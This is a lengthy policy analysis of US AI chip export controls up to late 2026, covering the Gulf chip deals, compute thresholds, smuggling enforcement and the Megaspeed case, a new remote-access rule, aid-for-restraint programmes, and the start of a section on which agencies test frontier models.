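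Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, arranged to buy an initial 18,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. In Abu Dhabi, Trump and the Emirati president unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus. G42 would build the campus, and American companies would run data centres there. Reuters reported preliminary terms that would let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies.

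David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, helped lead the negotiations and defended the agreements in public. Commerce still had to license the chips, which gave its secretary, Howard Lutnick, a second chance to bargain. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2025 that he was holding back approvals until the UAE settled its promised investments in the United States. In November Commerce authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. That week Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed an AI partnership with the Saudi foreign minister.

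The White House therefore set the terms, Commerce controlled the timing, and State supplied the diplomatic framework. Under the Diffusion Rule, State and Commerce would have led the talks, and a published cap would have limited what they could offer. The administration has since added a programme to promote exports of American AI to other countries.

The published security terms are general. The UAE agreed to bring its national security rules closer to America's and to prevent diversion, and Commerce made the November sales conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Its announcement did not specify how often inspectors would visit or who could rent the computers. Anyone could read and criticise the Diffusion Rule's conditions, which is an advantage of regulations over deals.

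The two approaches differed less in the quantity of chips they allowed than they appeared to in the headlines. A GB300 scores roughly 40,000 or more on the rule's performance measure, so 35,000 of them total at least 1.4 billion, nearly twice the old cap for an entire tier-two country. But a single validated company could have held 1.58 billion by the end of 2025, and BIS had designed that status for companies like G42. The preliminary figure of 500,000 chips a year is a much larger departure, although most of those chips were for American operators, which the rule would have limited by share rather than by number.

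Sacks argued that diversion was easy to detect because AI servers are large, heavy racks that an inspector can count. Counting helps detect smuggling, but it cannot show whether a Chinese company is renting the racks from abroad, which was one of the fears behind the 2023 controls. Operators can check for such rentals in customer records and computer logs, so the agreements depend heavily on the American companies running the data centres and on G42 and Humain.

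### What the 10^26 threshold would have missed

BIS chose training operations as a stand-in for capability because developers know a model's computing budget before training starts. It expected models trained with more than 10^26 operations to make dangerous activities significantly easier, but said it would consider better measures as they became available. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which supports such limits, likewise advised regulators to update them and combine them with other measures.

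The main worry in 2025 was that a fixed compute threshold would cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that 45 to 148 models would exceed 10^26 training operations by the end of 2028.

Evidence of the opposite problem came in December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Anthropic clarified that this figure includes the later stages of training, according to a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), so it counts roughly what the rule would have counted.

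If the rule had survived, its weight control would not have covered most of the year's Claude models. Anthropic could have stored them in a tier-two data centre without a licence under that control and without its security conditions. The rule used the same threshold in the provision on foreign-trained models, the warning sign for cloud providers and the promise that chip buyers made about renting out computing power, so none of these would have covered such models either. Anthropic's largest models may still have been covered, since a commenter on the same forum page pointed out that the word "most" leaves room for Mythos and Fable to exceed the threshold. Other developers generally keep their figures secret.

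A related weakness of the chip caps is that they would have allowed large training runs. Suppose a tier-two country put its full allowance of 50,000 chips into one cluster and ran them at 40% of their rated speed. The cluster would perform about 2 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 operations in roughly two months, though BIS had meant the allowance to support only models short of the frontier. Even the 1,700 chips that a buyer could import without a licence would reach 10^25 in under six months. Chips alone don't supply the training methods that make Anthropic's models efficient, but the caps would have offered less protection as such methods spread.

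The rule would automatically raise its compute threshold as open models improved, but it had no automatic way to lower the threshold when developers learned to do more with less compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains why that became possible. Pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, once took 90–99% of training compute and predicted capability fairly well. Developers now also rely on distillation, machine-written training data and extra training in reasoning, and common ways of counting compute often omit some of that work.

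Anthropic's proposed remedy is a lower compute threshold. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that the company has recommended 10^25 FLOPs for large developers since June, and that its co-founder Sam McCandlish also wants regulators to consider models' capabilities. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. For export licensing, though, a 10^25 threshold would revive the earlier concern. Kumar and Manning expected between 103 and 306 models to exceed that level by the end of 2028, and BIS had already concluded that controlling weights below 10^26 would be ineffective because similar models were available abroad.

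A test of capability would avoid both errors, but someone has to run it on each model, and a developer cannot know the result before training. The government has since moved in that direction. Order 14409 relies on a classified measure of hacking ability, and officials restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 by sending the company a letter.

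## Catching diverted chips: enforcement and the November 2026 rule

A licence determines who may buy a chip, but someone else can still end up using it. The buyer can resell it, ship it on under a false label, or keep it in place and rent it to a Chinese company over the internet. No single agency tracks chips across all three routes.

### From the sale to the smuggler

Diversion often starts with an ordinary order. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hao Global, a small company in the Houston area, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, or about 5,000 chips at around $30,000 each. According to the Justice Department's December 2025 announcement, the shipping papers misdescribed the goods and hid the recipients, and the chips went to mainland China, Hong Kong and elsewhere. The scheme received more than $50 million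 in wire transfers from China. Both Hsu and the company pleaded guilty in October 2025, and Hsu faced up to ten years in prison.

In a related case, prosecutors alleged that buyers told sellers the chips were for customers in the United States, Taiwan or Thailand, where no licence was needed. Workers in American warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with labels for an invented company, Sandkyan, before the chips left the country.

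Several parties could have stopped such a shipment, and each sees a different part of the route.

| Stage | Who can stop the chip | What they see | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | Nvidia, server makers and distributors | The order, the buyer and the stated use | A front company with plausible papers |
| Departure | Customs officers and BIS agents | The export declaration and, if they open it, the crate | Chips described as cheap computer parts |
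| Arrival abroad | BIS's export-control officers at US embassies; the host government | The building and the racks in it | Chips that leave after the visit |
| Rental | The data-centre operator | Customer records and computer logs | A Chinese parent behind a local customer |
| Afterwards | Intelligence agencies, BIS agents, the FBI and federal prosecutors | Payments, messages and informants | Evidence that they cannot use in open court |

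In an end-use check, an officer visits the buyer's premises abroad to see whether the chips are there and being used as the licence or order specified. The officer has no police powers in another country and depends on its government for access. That government may also bring its own case. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about the destination of servers that may have contained Nvidia chips.

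### How much BIS can check

BIS had fewer than 600 employees in 2024, including the people who write rules and review licences. About a dozen export-control officers worked abroad, and one in Singapore covered most of Southeast Asia. In a 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little of this smuggling anyone can observe. If the middle figure is right, a scheme the size of Hao Global's accounts for only a few per cent of a year's smuggling.

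BIS raised its request for enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million, S&P Global (2026) reported in July. That is more than the $223 million it requested for all its work in 2025. At the budget hearing, Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should look at BIS's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler, the head of BIS, answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

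Self's question matters because funding pays for agents and visits, but senior officials decide what happens to the cases. The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, became the main test of those decisions in 2026.

### Megaspeed and the Nvidia affair

Megaspeed runs data centres and bought very large numbers of Nvidia chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites press reports of $12 billion in deals between the two companies and says some of the chips may have gone to China.

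The official account, a joint statement that the Department of Justice (2026) issued with Commerce on 17 November, suggests that nearly every part of the enforcement process worked. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That same month BIS agents and Singaporean police did an on-site end-use check and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

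Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarises a less flattering account from the New York Times, based mostly on unnamed officials. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel emailed the BIS investigators and said Kessler had permitted the contact. The staff declined a meeting and forwarded the emails, and within hours Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Later that year Commerce paused its own work at the Justice Department's request.

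The two accounts overlap more than the dispute over them suggests. In both, the case moves to the Justice Department, which is normal once investigators suspect a crime, and Kessler's reported instruction is what a careful official would write. But the joint statement doesn't mention the lawyer's emails or when the department took over. Democrats in Congress are investigating whether Nvidia's contacts influenced the inquiry, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026).

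The Megaspeed case became a public scandal in November 2026 after press reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had had a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of working for the Chinese government. Huang resigned on 12 November. The Associated Press could not independently confirm the reports (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*, 2026). The Justice Department has not determined whether the executive was a Chinese agent, and Beijing denies it, according to a Taiwanese news report, *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, says that the executive left in August 2025, and has hired outside lawyers to investigate. The joint statement did not announce any charges or give a number of chips.

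According to Public Trust Tracker, the Times reported that a highly classified memo about the relationship reached senior officials before President Trump's trip to China in May 2026. The government has not released the memo. Singapore had asked Washington for help in September 2025 and said that it received "limited information or assistance". An embassy can arrange a joint inspection, but it can't make prosecutors and intelligence agencies share their information afterwards.

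Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes a CBS News report that dozens of Commerce investigations into Nvidia chips nearly stopped in 2025. One former official said "cases died inside Commerce". Investigators reportedly grew so frustrated with interference by Lutnick and others that they began sending cases to the FBI.

The two departments point out that, under Trump, prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six investigations over chips worth billions of dollars, and that export-control fines have risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration. Some of these prosecutions are large, but they don't answer the allegation, because a department can bring six cases while dozens of others stall. The fines also cover all export controls, not just those on chips. If the CBS account is right, the FBI served as a way around a blocked agency,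 but this works only when the evidence points to a crime. An agent who merely thinks a buyer is too risky to supply has to persuade Commerce.

### Why the blacklist stopped growing

The usual tool for a risky buyer is the Entity List, BIS's export blacklist. Once a foreign company is on it, every seller needs a licence to supply that company with the American goods its entry covers, and BIS usually refuses to grant one. The government needs much less proof to list a company than to convict it.

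BIS added no company to the list between October 2025 and at least mid-July 2026. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called this the longest gap since 2008, according to S&P Global. Megaspeed was still not on the list on 17 November.

The most likely explanation for the pause is the trade truce with China. In late September 2025, BIS extended the blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones, so that a listed firm could no longer buy through a subsidiary. Shortly afterwards, China announced wide controls on rare earths, metals that many American factories need. Trump and Xi Jinping met on 30 October, and each side agreed to hold back its measures for a year. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) put the American half into effect that November. The pause began at the same time, and new listings of Chinese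 companies would have put the truce at risk. But the suspension notice covers only subsidiaries, and no published agreement is known to bar new listings.

The truce explains less about Megaspeed because the company is Singaporean. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 13 November that his department had pushed to blacklist it, but that "Commerce has the pen". Three days later, Trump said of Lutnick, "He might have delayed it." By then, Lutnick and the other cabinet secretaries had been in dispute over suspected diverters for months.

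Nvidia refused to sell to Megaspeed at least 17 months before any government listing. The refusal was useful, but it came after federal investigators had requested records, and it bound only Nvidia.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS released a new rule within days of Huang's resignation, and it took effect on 19 November. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called it the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal probably sped up the rule's release more than it caused BIS to write it. The rule is 132 pages long, which few agencies could write in four days, and the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes it as long awaited.

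The November 2026 rule is "interim final", which means it applies immediately and the public can comment afterwards, until 19 January 2027.

The rule deals mainly with rented chips. BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, because no hardware or software changed hands. But companies with a Chinese parent had needed a licence to buy advanced chips since November 2023, wherever they were located, as BIS reminded sellers in guidance of 31 May 2026. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains the guidance. A Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a licence to buy the chips, but could rent them from a local data centre without one.

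The new rule leaves the old opinions partly in place and restricts the hardware. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips abroad needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Export law treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so sellers can't avoid the licence requirement by not asking who will use the chips.

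"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure the Diffusion Rule also used. That is about 760 H100s, or 200 of the newer GB300s. At 40% of their rated speed, 760 H100s would take about a year to perform 10^25 training operations.

Suppose a Malaysian operator has 5,000 H100s and rents 700 of them to a company in Shenzhen. That comes to about 11 million units, which is below the limit. If the operator rents out another 300, the total rises to nearly 16 million, and it needs a licence even though no chip has moved. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the control covers such changes of use after the original sale. The control also adds together "linked" data centres, which share work over a network as one system, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting the chips between two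 buildings. Operators that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing future supplies.

Some rentals remain outside the rule. The Shenzhen company could apparently rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators. Scattered chips are poorly suited to training one large model, which the rule is meant to prevent, but they can run finished models for many users. Rentals from data centres inside the United States also seem to fall outside the rule, because the chips have never been exported.

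The second main change concerns five countries that Lutnick judged to present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips there, unless the buyer has American headquarters or an American parent and the exporter reports the transaction. This exemption favours American cloud companies over local ones, much as the Diffusion Rule did. It is defensible on security grounds, because Washington can reach an American company's records and executives far more easily. Singapore's government, which helped to inspect Megaspeed, may still find it odd that the rule treats its own companies as the greater risk.

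The same regulation formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, 18 months after BIS stopped enforcing it, and removes the control on model weights. It also tightens the checks that chip factories must make before they treat an advanced chip as uncontrolled.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the President's security staff. This statement is unusual because Treasury has no vote on ordinary chip licences, yet it helped write a regulation in another department's field, and that department publicly acknowledged it. With Lutnick under investigation by the press and Congress, the White House may have wanted others involved in the drafting. BIS must still enforce the rule with the same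 agents and officers as before, and they have much more to check because remote rentals involve no shipment for customs to inspect.

### Tracking chips and policing customers

Two bills in Congress address the same gaps by other means. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before they can be exported. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved or that someone had tampered with it. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by a large majority in January 2026, would extend the 2018 export-control statute to the use of chips over a network. BIS based the November rule on the existing statute rather than wait for that bill. Both bills will lapse with this Congress on 3 January 2027 unless they have passed both houses by then.

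The bills would catch different violations. A location check would have exposed Hao Global's chips as soon as someone switched them on in China and they responded to a signal, but it would not flag a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents. The remote-access bill covers such rentals but not smuggled chips. It would also give BIS firmer legal ground than a regulation that reaches rentals through controls on the hardware. Morrison Foerster already calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, and operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have an obvious argument to make in court.

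Nvidia opposed built-in controls in August 2025, arguing that kill switches and back doors would give hackers a way in and destroy trust in American technology. Chinese regulators had just summoned the company over suspected back doors in the H20, so the commercial worry was real. But reporting a chip's rough location is much less intrusive than letting an outsider switch it off, and Nvidia developed optional location software later that year.

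The technical argument reflects a dispute about how far a chip maker should police its customers. The November rule extends that duty to chip exporters, data centres and foreign factories, requiring "robust due diligence" that includes checks on who owns their customers. The practical case for this is that Nvidia and the server makers know who ordered what, hear from customers who need repairs and software, and can refuse an order the same day, while BIS has about a dozen people abroad.

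The companies reply that they often sell through several intermediaries and have no power to search a warehouse or demand bank records. Nvidia also says that smuggled chips are a poor investment because it doesn't support them. Both points have some merit, but the customer a seller should question most closely may also be one of its largest, as Megaspeed reportedly was. A seller's checks can stop careless smugglers and produce records for investigators, but they are a poor substitute for government officials, who don't lose a sale when they blacklist a buyer.

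## USAID, the State Department and help offered in return for restraint

American inspectors can enter a foreign data centre only if the host government agrees, and that government may lose investment by helping them. Nuclear negotiators faced a similar problem in the 1950s and offered civilian technology in return for cooperation. An aid agency can therefore belong in a non-proliferation plan, since aid can give countries a reason to accept terms that export controls enforce by withholding technology from those that refuse.

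### Atoms for Peace and the nuclear bargain

President Eisenhower set out the idea in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. The United States would share civilian nuclear technology under international supervision. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and check that nobody diverted it to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made the exchange explicit. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, the treaty confirmed their right to civilian nuclear technology and obliged members that could supply it to help.

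Sharing nuclear technology sometimes backfired. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a peaceful explosion. Supplier countries then formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on stricter export rules. A country that breaks such a promise can keep running a reactor it owns, at least for a while, but it still needs new deliveries if it buys its fuel abroad.

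### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, adapted the nuclear bargain to AI. Members of his proposed agreement would make three commitments:

- They would regulate frontier models on their territory, under common standards limited to catastrophic risks.
- Those that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members.
- They would keep high-risk models, and the chips needed to build them, from countries outside the agreement.

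The benefits would compensate poorer countries for the cost of regulation, and the export controls would stop non-members from undercutting members that regulate. An international body would write the standards, and each government would put them into its own law. The body's experts and other member countries would check compliance, and a country that broke the rules could lose access to frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe thought the United States and its allies could make that threat because they contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

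The benefits could include cheap access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training or cash. Much of this is ordinary work for an aid agency. But O'Keefe warned that a recipient might take chips or model weights and then leave the agreement, much as India kept its reactor.

A government that receives 10,000 chips for its own data centre could keep using them for years after it stops enforcing the rules. If it received the same computing power from a data centre run by an American company, the company could close its account the same day. Remote access is therefore safer for the supplier, but many governments would like it less because they could be cut off.

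O'Keefe listed other difficulties himself. AI chips have many more harmless uses than enriched uranium does. Nobody knows whether inspectors could verify, at an acceptable cost, how a country uses its chips, and nuclear inspection took decades to develop. Governments may be lenient with their own leading companies, or build frontier models themselves. Arms-control bodies are often short of money, and China is trying to build its own chip industry, which would weaken the threat of exclusion.

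The United States would also be asking other countries to accept rules that it has not adopted. O'Keefe's first commitment is regulation at home, but in 2026 the country has no mandatory licensing of frontier models.

### What USAID did on AI

USAID managed more than $40 billion in the 2023 fiscal year, and AI was a very small part of its work. In 2022 it published an AI action plan, mainly about using the technology responsibly in aid projects. President Biden's executive order on AI gave the agency two larger tasks in October 2023, and it completed both in September 2024.

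USAID wrote the *AI in Global Development Playbook* with the State Department and NIST. Biden's order required them to adapt NIST's framework for managing AI risks to conditions outside the United States. The playbook gave advice on skills, data, computing infrastructure and governance. State and USAID also prepared the *Global AI Research Agenda* with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation. It set priorities for research on AI in other countries, including AI's effects on jobs.

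The budgets for this help were modest. In November 2024, when Commerce and State launched an international network of AI safety institutes, USAID set aside $3.8 million for that financial year to help its partner countries study and use AI safely. State could offer more, largely because companies paid for it. In September 2024 it announced a partnership in which eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, committed more than $100 million to computing access, training and local data in developing countries. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 also gave State $500 million over five years, to be spent in coordination with USAID and the export-finance agencies, but that money was for secure telecommunications and semiconductor supply chains.

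Very little of this work was non-proliferation. USAID and State wrote the playbook and the research agenda to help poorer countries benefit from AI and avoid common harms. They did not make help conditional on a government controlling chips, guarding weights or regulating frontier models. The $3.8 million came closest because it supported safety research, but one of the named research subjects was the risk from AI-generated media, which has little to do with weapons. The programmes also had almost no time to produce results, because the next administration froze foreign aid four months after the two documents appeared.

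### The closure of USAID

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's AI order and ordered a 90-day pause in foreign aid. USAID's website, which carried the playbook, went offline at the start of February, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio became the agency's acting head. On 10 March Rubio announced that the government was cancelling 83% of USAID's programmes, about 5,200 contracts. He said they did not serve the national interest, or even harmed it. The State Department took over the remaining 1,000 or so contracts, and USAID stopped providing foreign aid on 1 July.

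Neither the order that required the two AI documents nor the agency that was to carry them out remains in place. The State Department inherited the legal means to offer foreign aid, but far fewer programmes and staff than USAID had.

The administration justified the merger by arguing that aid should follow foreign policy. This is an advantage in bargaining over AI, because the department that negotiates restrictions can also offer something in exchange. But USAID had missions in more than 60 countries, with staff who knew the local ministries. *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that Commerce and State officials were already warning in July 2026 that they had too few people for their growing commercial diplomacy work.

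### The American AI Exports Program

Commerce now makes the main American offer on AI, which is to sell it abroad. President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by Executive Order 14320 in July 2025. Commerce has since renamed it the American SI Exports Program, after "Super Intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI.

Companies form a consortium under an American lead member and put together a package with five layers: hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. The Commerce Secretary decides whether the package serves the national interest, after consulting State, Defense, Energy and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The conditions appear in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026):

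- Commerce presumes that the hardware meets its test for American content if at least 51% of the value comes from manufacturing in the United States. A package that falls short can still qualify.
- Americans must normally own and control at least 51% of the company that owns the model. An open-weight model from elsewhere can qualify if an American company adapts, secures and supports it, but not if it comes from a "country of concern" such as China.
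- In exceptional cases a foreign company can supply most of the hardware or the models, but only for its own country.

Approved packages go on a menu that American officials show to foreign governments and companies. The consortium can also get priority in the review of related export licences and in referrals for federal loans, though Commerce guarantees neither a licence nor a loan.

Commerce was due to ask for proposals for the programme by October 2025 but opened applications only on 1 April 2026, after a rollout that Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described as delayed and sometimes confused. By the 30 June deadline it had 78 applications, three times as many as it expected. Under its own timetable, it should have decided by about 19 September on any complete application filed on the day of the deadline. It named the first 33 consortia on 16 November.

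Only 19 companies, including Microsoft, IBM and Snowflake, lead those 33 consortia, because several lead more than one. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026) reports that selection brings government support but no export contract. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) says Commerce was due to open a second route on 30 November for groups formed around a single deal, which need to supply only the layers the customer wants.

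Federal loans are unlikely to change much for the largest companies. The Export-Import Bank had about $100 billion left to lend in September 2025, and the International Development Finance Corporation, which invests in poorer countries, can hold up to $205 billion in investments over six years. Both also have to finance mines, power plants and other projects. *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, proposed reserving up to a quarter of the total, or about $75 billion, for AI. That would be $12.5 billion a year over six years, while the five largest American builders of AI infrastructure planned to spend at least $660 billion in 2026 alone.

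The money could matter more for a small company or a risky market, if Commerce chooses deals that need it. Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) argued that the programme was likely to take credit for sales that companies would have made anyway. The programme's first publicised project was a data centre in South Korea, a close ally that already buys from American firms. Commerce had named no priority countries and explained its four selection factors in fewer than 70 words. It did tell applicants that their case would be stronger in markets where American support could sway a choice between American and Chinese products. But the commentary also noted that deals needing government help often have the weakest business case, a problem that clearer rules would not solve.

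### Pax Silica

The State Department offers membership of Pax Silica, a group it launched in December 2025 under Jacob Helberg to secure the supplies that AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. A month earlier, Washington had suspended part of its blacklist under pressure from China's rare-earth controls. Pax Silica's declared aim is economic security, but other sources of supply could also help non-proliferation by making it easier for the United States to keep its export controls in place under such pressure.

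Among the coalition's members, Australia has minerals, Japan and South Korea make chips and chip materials, and the UAE and Qatar have energy and money to invest. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) counts eleven initial signatories, and the coalition later had more than 20. Taiwan and the Netherlands take part but have not signed. They matter most to any threat of exclusion because a Taiwanese company makes about 90% of advanced AI chips and a Dutch company makes the only machines that can print the chips' finest features.

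State offers members "concierge" help in buying American AI. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reports that in August 2026 State added a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies. State also said in March that it would seek $250 million in foreign assistance for a Pax Silica Fund. The request is about 66 times what USAID set aside for AI safety in partner countries, but the money would go to mineral processing, infrastructure and factories. The Atlantic Council criticised the coalition for leaving out many mineral-producing countries, most of which also lack the money to buy AI on their own. O'Keefe wanted to direct benefits to countries like these.

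| Arrangement | Who makes the offer | What the other country gets | What it promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Countries with nuclear technology | Civilian nuclear technology | No nuclear weapons; inspections |
| Chips for Peace, proposed in 2024 | The United States and its allies | Model access, computing capacity, training or cash | To regulate frontier models and keep dangerous ones from non-members |
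| USAID's AI work, to 2025 | USAID, with State and Commerce | Advice, training and research | Nothing specific to dangerous AI |
| American AI Exports Program | Commerce and American companies | American products, sometimes with loans | Payment, and any conditions in an export licence |
| Pax Silica | State | A role in the supply chain; help in buying American AI | Support for reliable supply chains; in some cases investment |

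The two current programmes therefore require much less restraint than the nuclear treaty. The closest American equivalents to the nuclear bargain are the Gulf agreements, in which the UAE accepted security terms in exchange for chips.

### Promotion and control in the same departments

Commerce named the 33 export consortia on the same day it released its new restrictions on chips and rented computing power. The five countries it singled out for their risk of diversion include Singapore, a member of Pax Silica. Two others, Brazil and Indonesia, were among the countries that IFP, a technology policy think tank, had recommended as priorities for American AI exports. That month Commerce also announced an agreement to let Qatar import tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to the department's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

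These seemingly contradictory decisions can fit together, as a hypothetical case shows. An Indonesian hospital group wants an AI system to read scans. If it rents computing power from an American company's data centre in Jakarta, the exporter supplying the centre's chips needs no licence under the new country rule, provided it reports the shipment. If the hospital group wants its own advanced chips, the exporter needs a licence. A place on Commerce's menu may speed up the review, but State, Defense and Energy still advise on it and can object. The United States therefore promotes American services in Indonesia and examines Indonesian ownership of chips more closely.

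IFP had favoured this approach on security grounds. An American cloud operator can check its customers, keep records of how they use the computers and cut them off, whereas a chip seller loses this control once the chips leave the country. The drawback is that Brazil, Indonesia and similar countries want to avoid depending on either Washington or Beijing, and cloud access, which is the easiest service to withdraw, makes them most dependent.

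Commerce can threaten countries as well as offer them products. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list of five without consulting the Secretary of State, provided he consults the national security adviser instead.

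State, Defense and Energy advise Commerce on which packages to promote, and later review the licences those packages need. An official whose department has endorsed a package may find it harder to oppose the sale. But reviewers who see a package early can ask for changes before a company signs a contract. The programme has produced too few known sales to show which happens more often.

Nuclear history offers precedents for both combining and separating the two jobs. The US Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974, largely because critics thought the promotion had weakened the regulation. The IAEA still does both, partly because its help gives countries a reason to accept its inspectors. Chip exports raise both Congress's concern about a regulator becoming too close to a domestic industry and the IAEA's need for the consent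 of foreign governments.

In *Washington Working to Expand AI Globally*, Tews (2025) welcomed Commerce's double role as a way to build alliances around American technology. In *Comments to ITA on the AI Exports Program*, Omaar (2025) wanted Commerce to make clear that the programme would expand exports and "not gatekeep" them. Companies also exert more pressure than they did during the Cold War. According to an article in Lawfare, the federal government paid for 65% of American research and development in 1960, so the leading technology companies depended on it and could do little to loosen export controls. Today's AI companies depend much more on customers.

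The America First Policy Institute makes the fullest case that exports are themselves protective. It argues that if other countries build on American chips, models and software, China will have less influence over them and American standards will spread. Chinese companies are already competing for these markets. The institute says that Transsion, Africa's largest phone maker, began installing Chinese models on its phones in 2025, and that more than 40% of African smartphone users now have one as their default. US officials can also attach security conditions to sales they support, such as requiring chips that can verify their location, but they have no say over Chinese sales.

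This argument is strongest for models that American companies run themselves, because the provider can refuse dangerous requests. But a customer who pays for Claude or GPT can still download a Chinese model, so a larger American market share mainly reduces the number of people who depend on Chinese suppliers and does not make the dangerous capability unavailable.

The argument is weaker for chips. Every large shipment gives BIS's few officers abroad another site to watch, and a refused buyer may currently have no equally good Chinese alternative. The America First Policy Institute accepts part of this concern. Before the November rule, it complained that large shipments to Malaysia, a known centre for diversion, usually needed no licence, while shipments to the Gulf faced detailed review.

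The institute and IFP both want exports to carry security requirements, so their positions are closer than their language suggests. IFP proposed a common minimum of customer checks, cybersecurity and anti-smuggling measures for any package that gives another country direct access to large numbers of advanced chips. Commerce's April call required applicants to describe their security measures and their plans for complying with export law, but set no minimum. BIS can still write a minimum into each licence, but a buyer would then learn the terms only after choosing the product.

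## Who tests frontier models: from the Commerce Department to the National Security Agency

Chip controls limit who can build a powerful model, but finding out what a finished model can do requires testing. In October 2024 President Biden chose a small civilian office at the Commerce Department to lead that work. In June 2026 President Trump gave the director of the NSA the power to decide which models are good enough at hacking to need special handling.

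### How NSM-25 divided the tests

Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25, 2024) divided the tests among agencies. It made the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, the companies' main contact in government. The institute would lead unclassified tests of frontier models, before and after release, with the companies' consent. It would check whether a model could help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons, and whether it could carry out harmful actions by itself.

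Other agencies took on the more secret subjects. The Energy Department, mainly through the NNSA, would test for nuclear and radiological risks and finish a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. The NSA's AI Security Center would run classified tests of whether a model could speed up cyberattacks. Energy, Homeland Security and the institute would plan classified tests for biological and chemical weapons risks.

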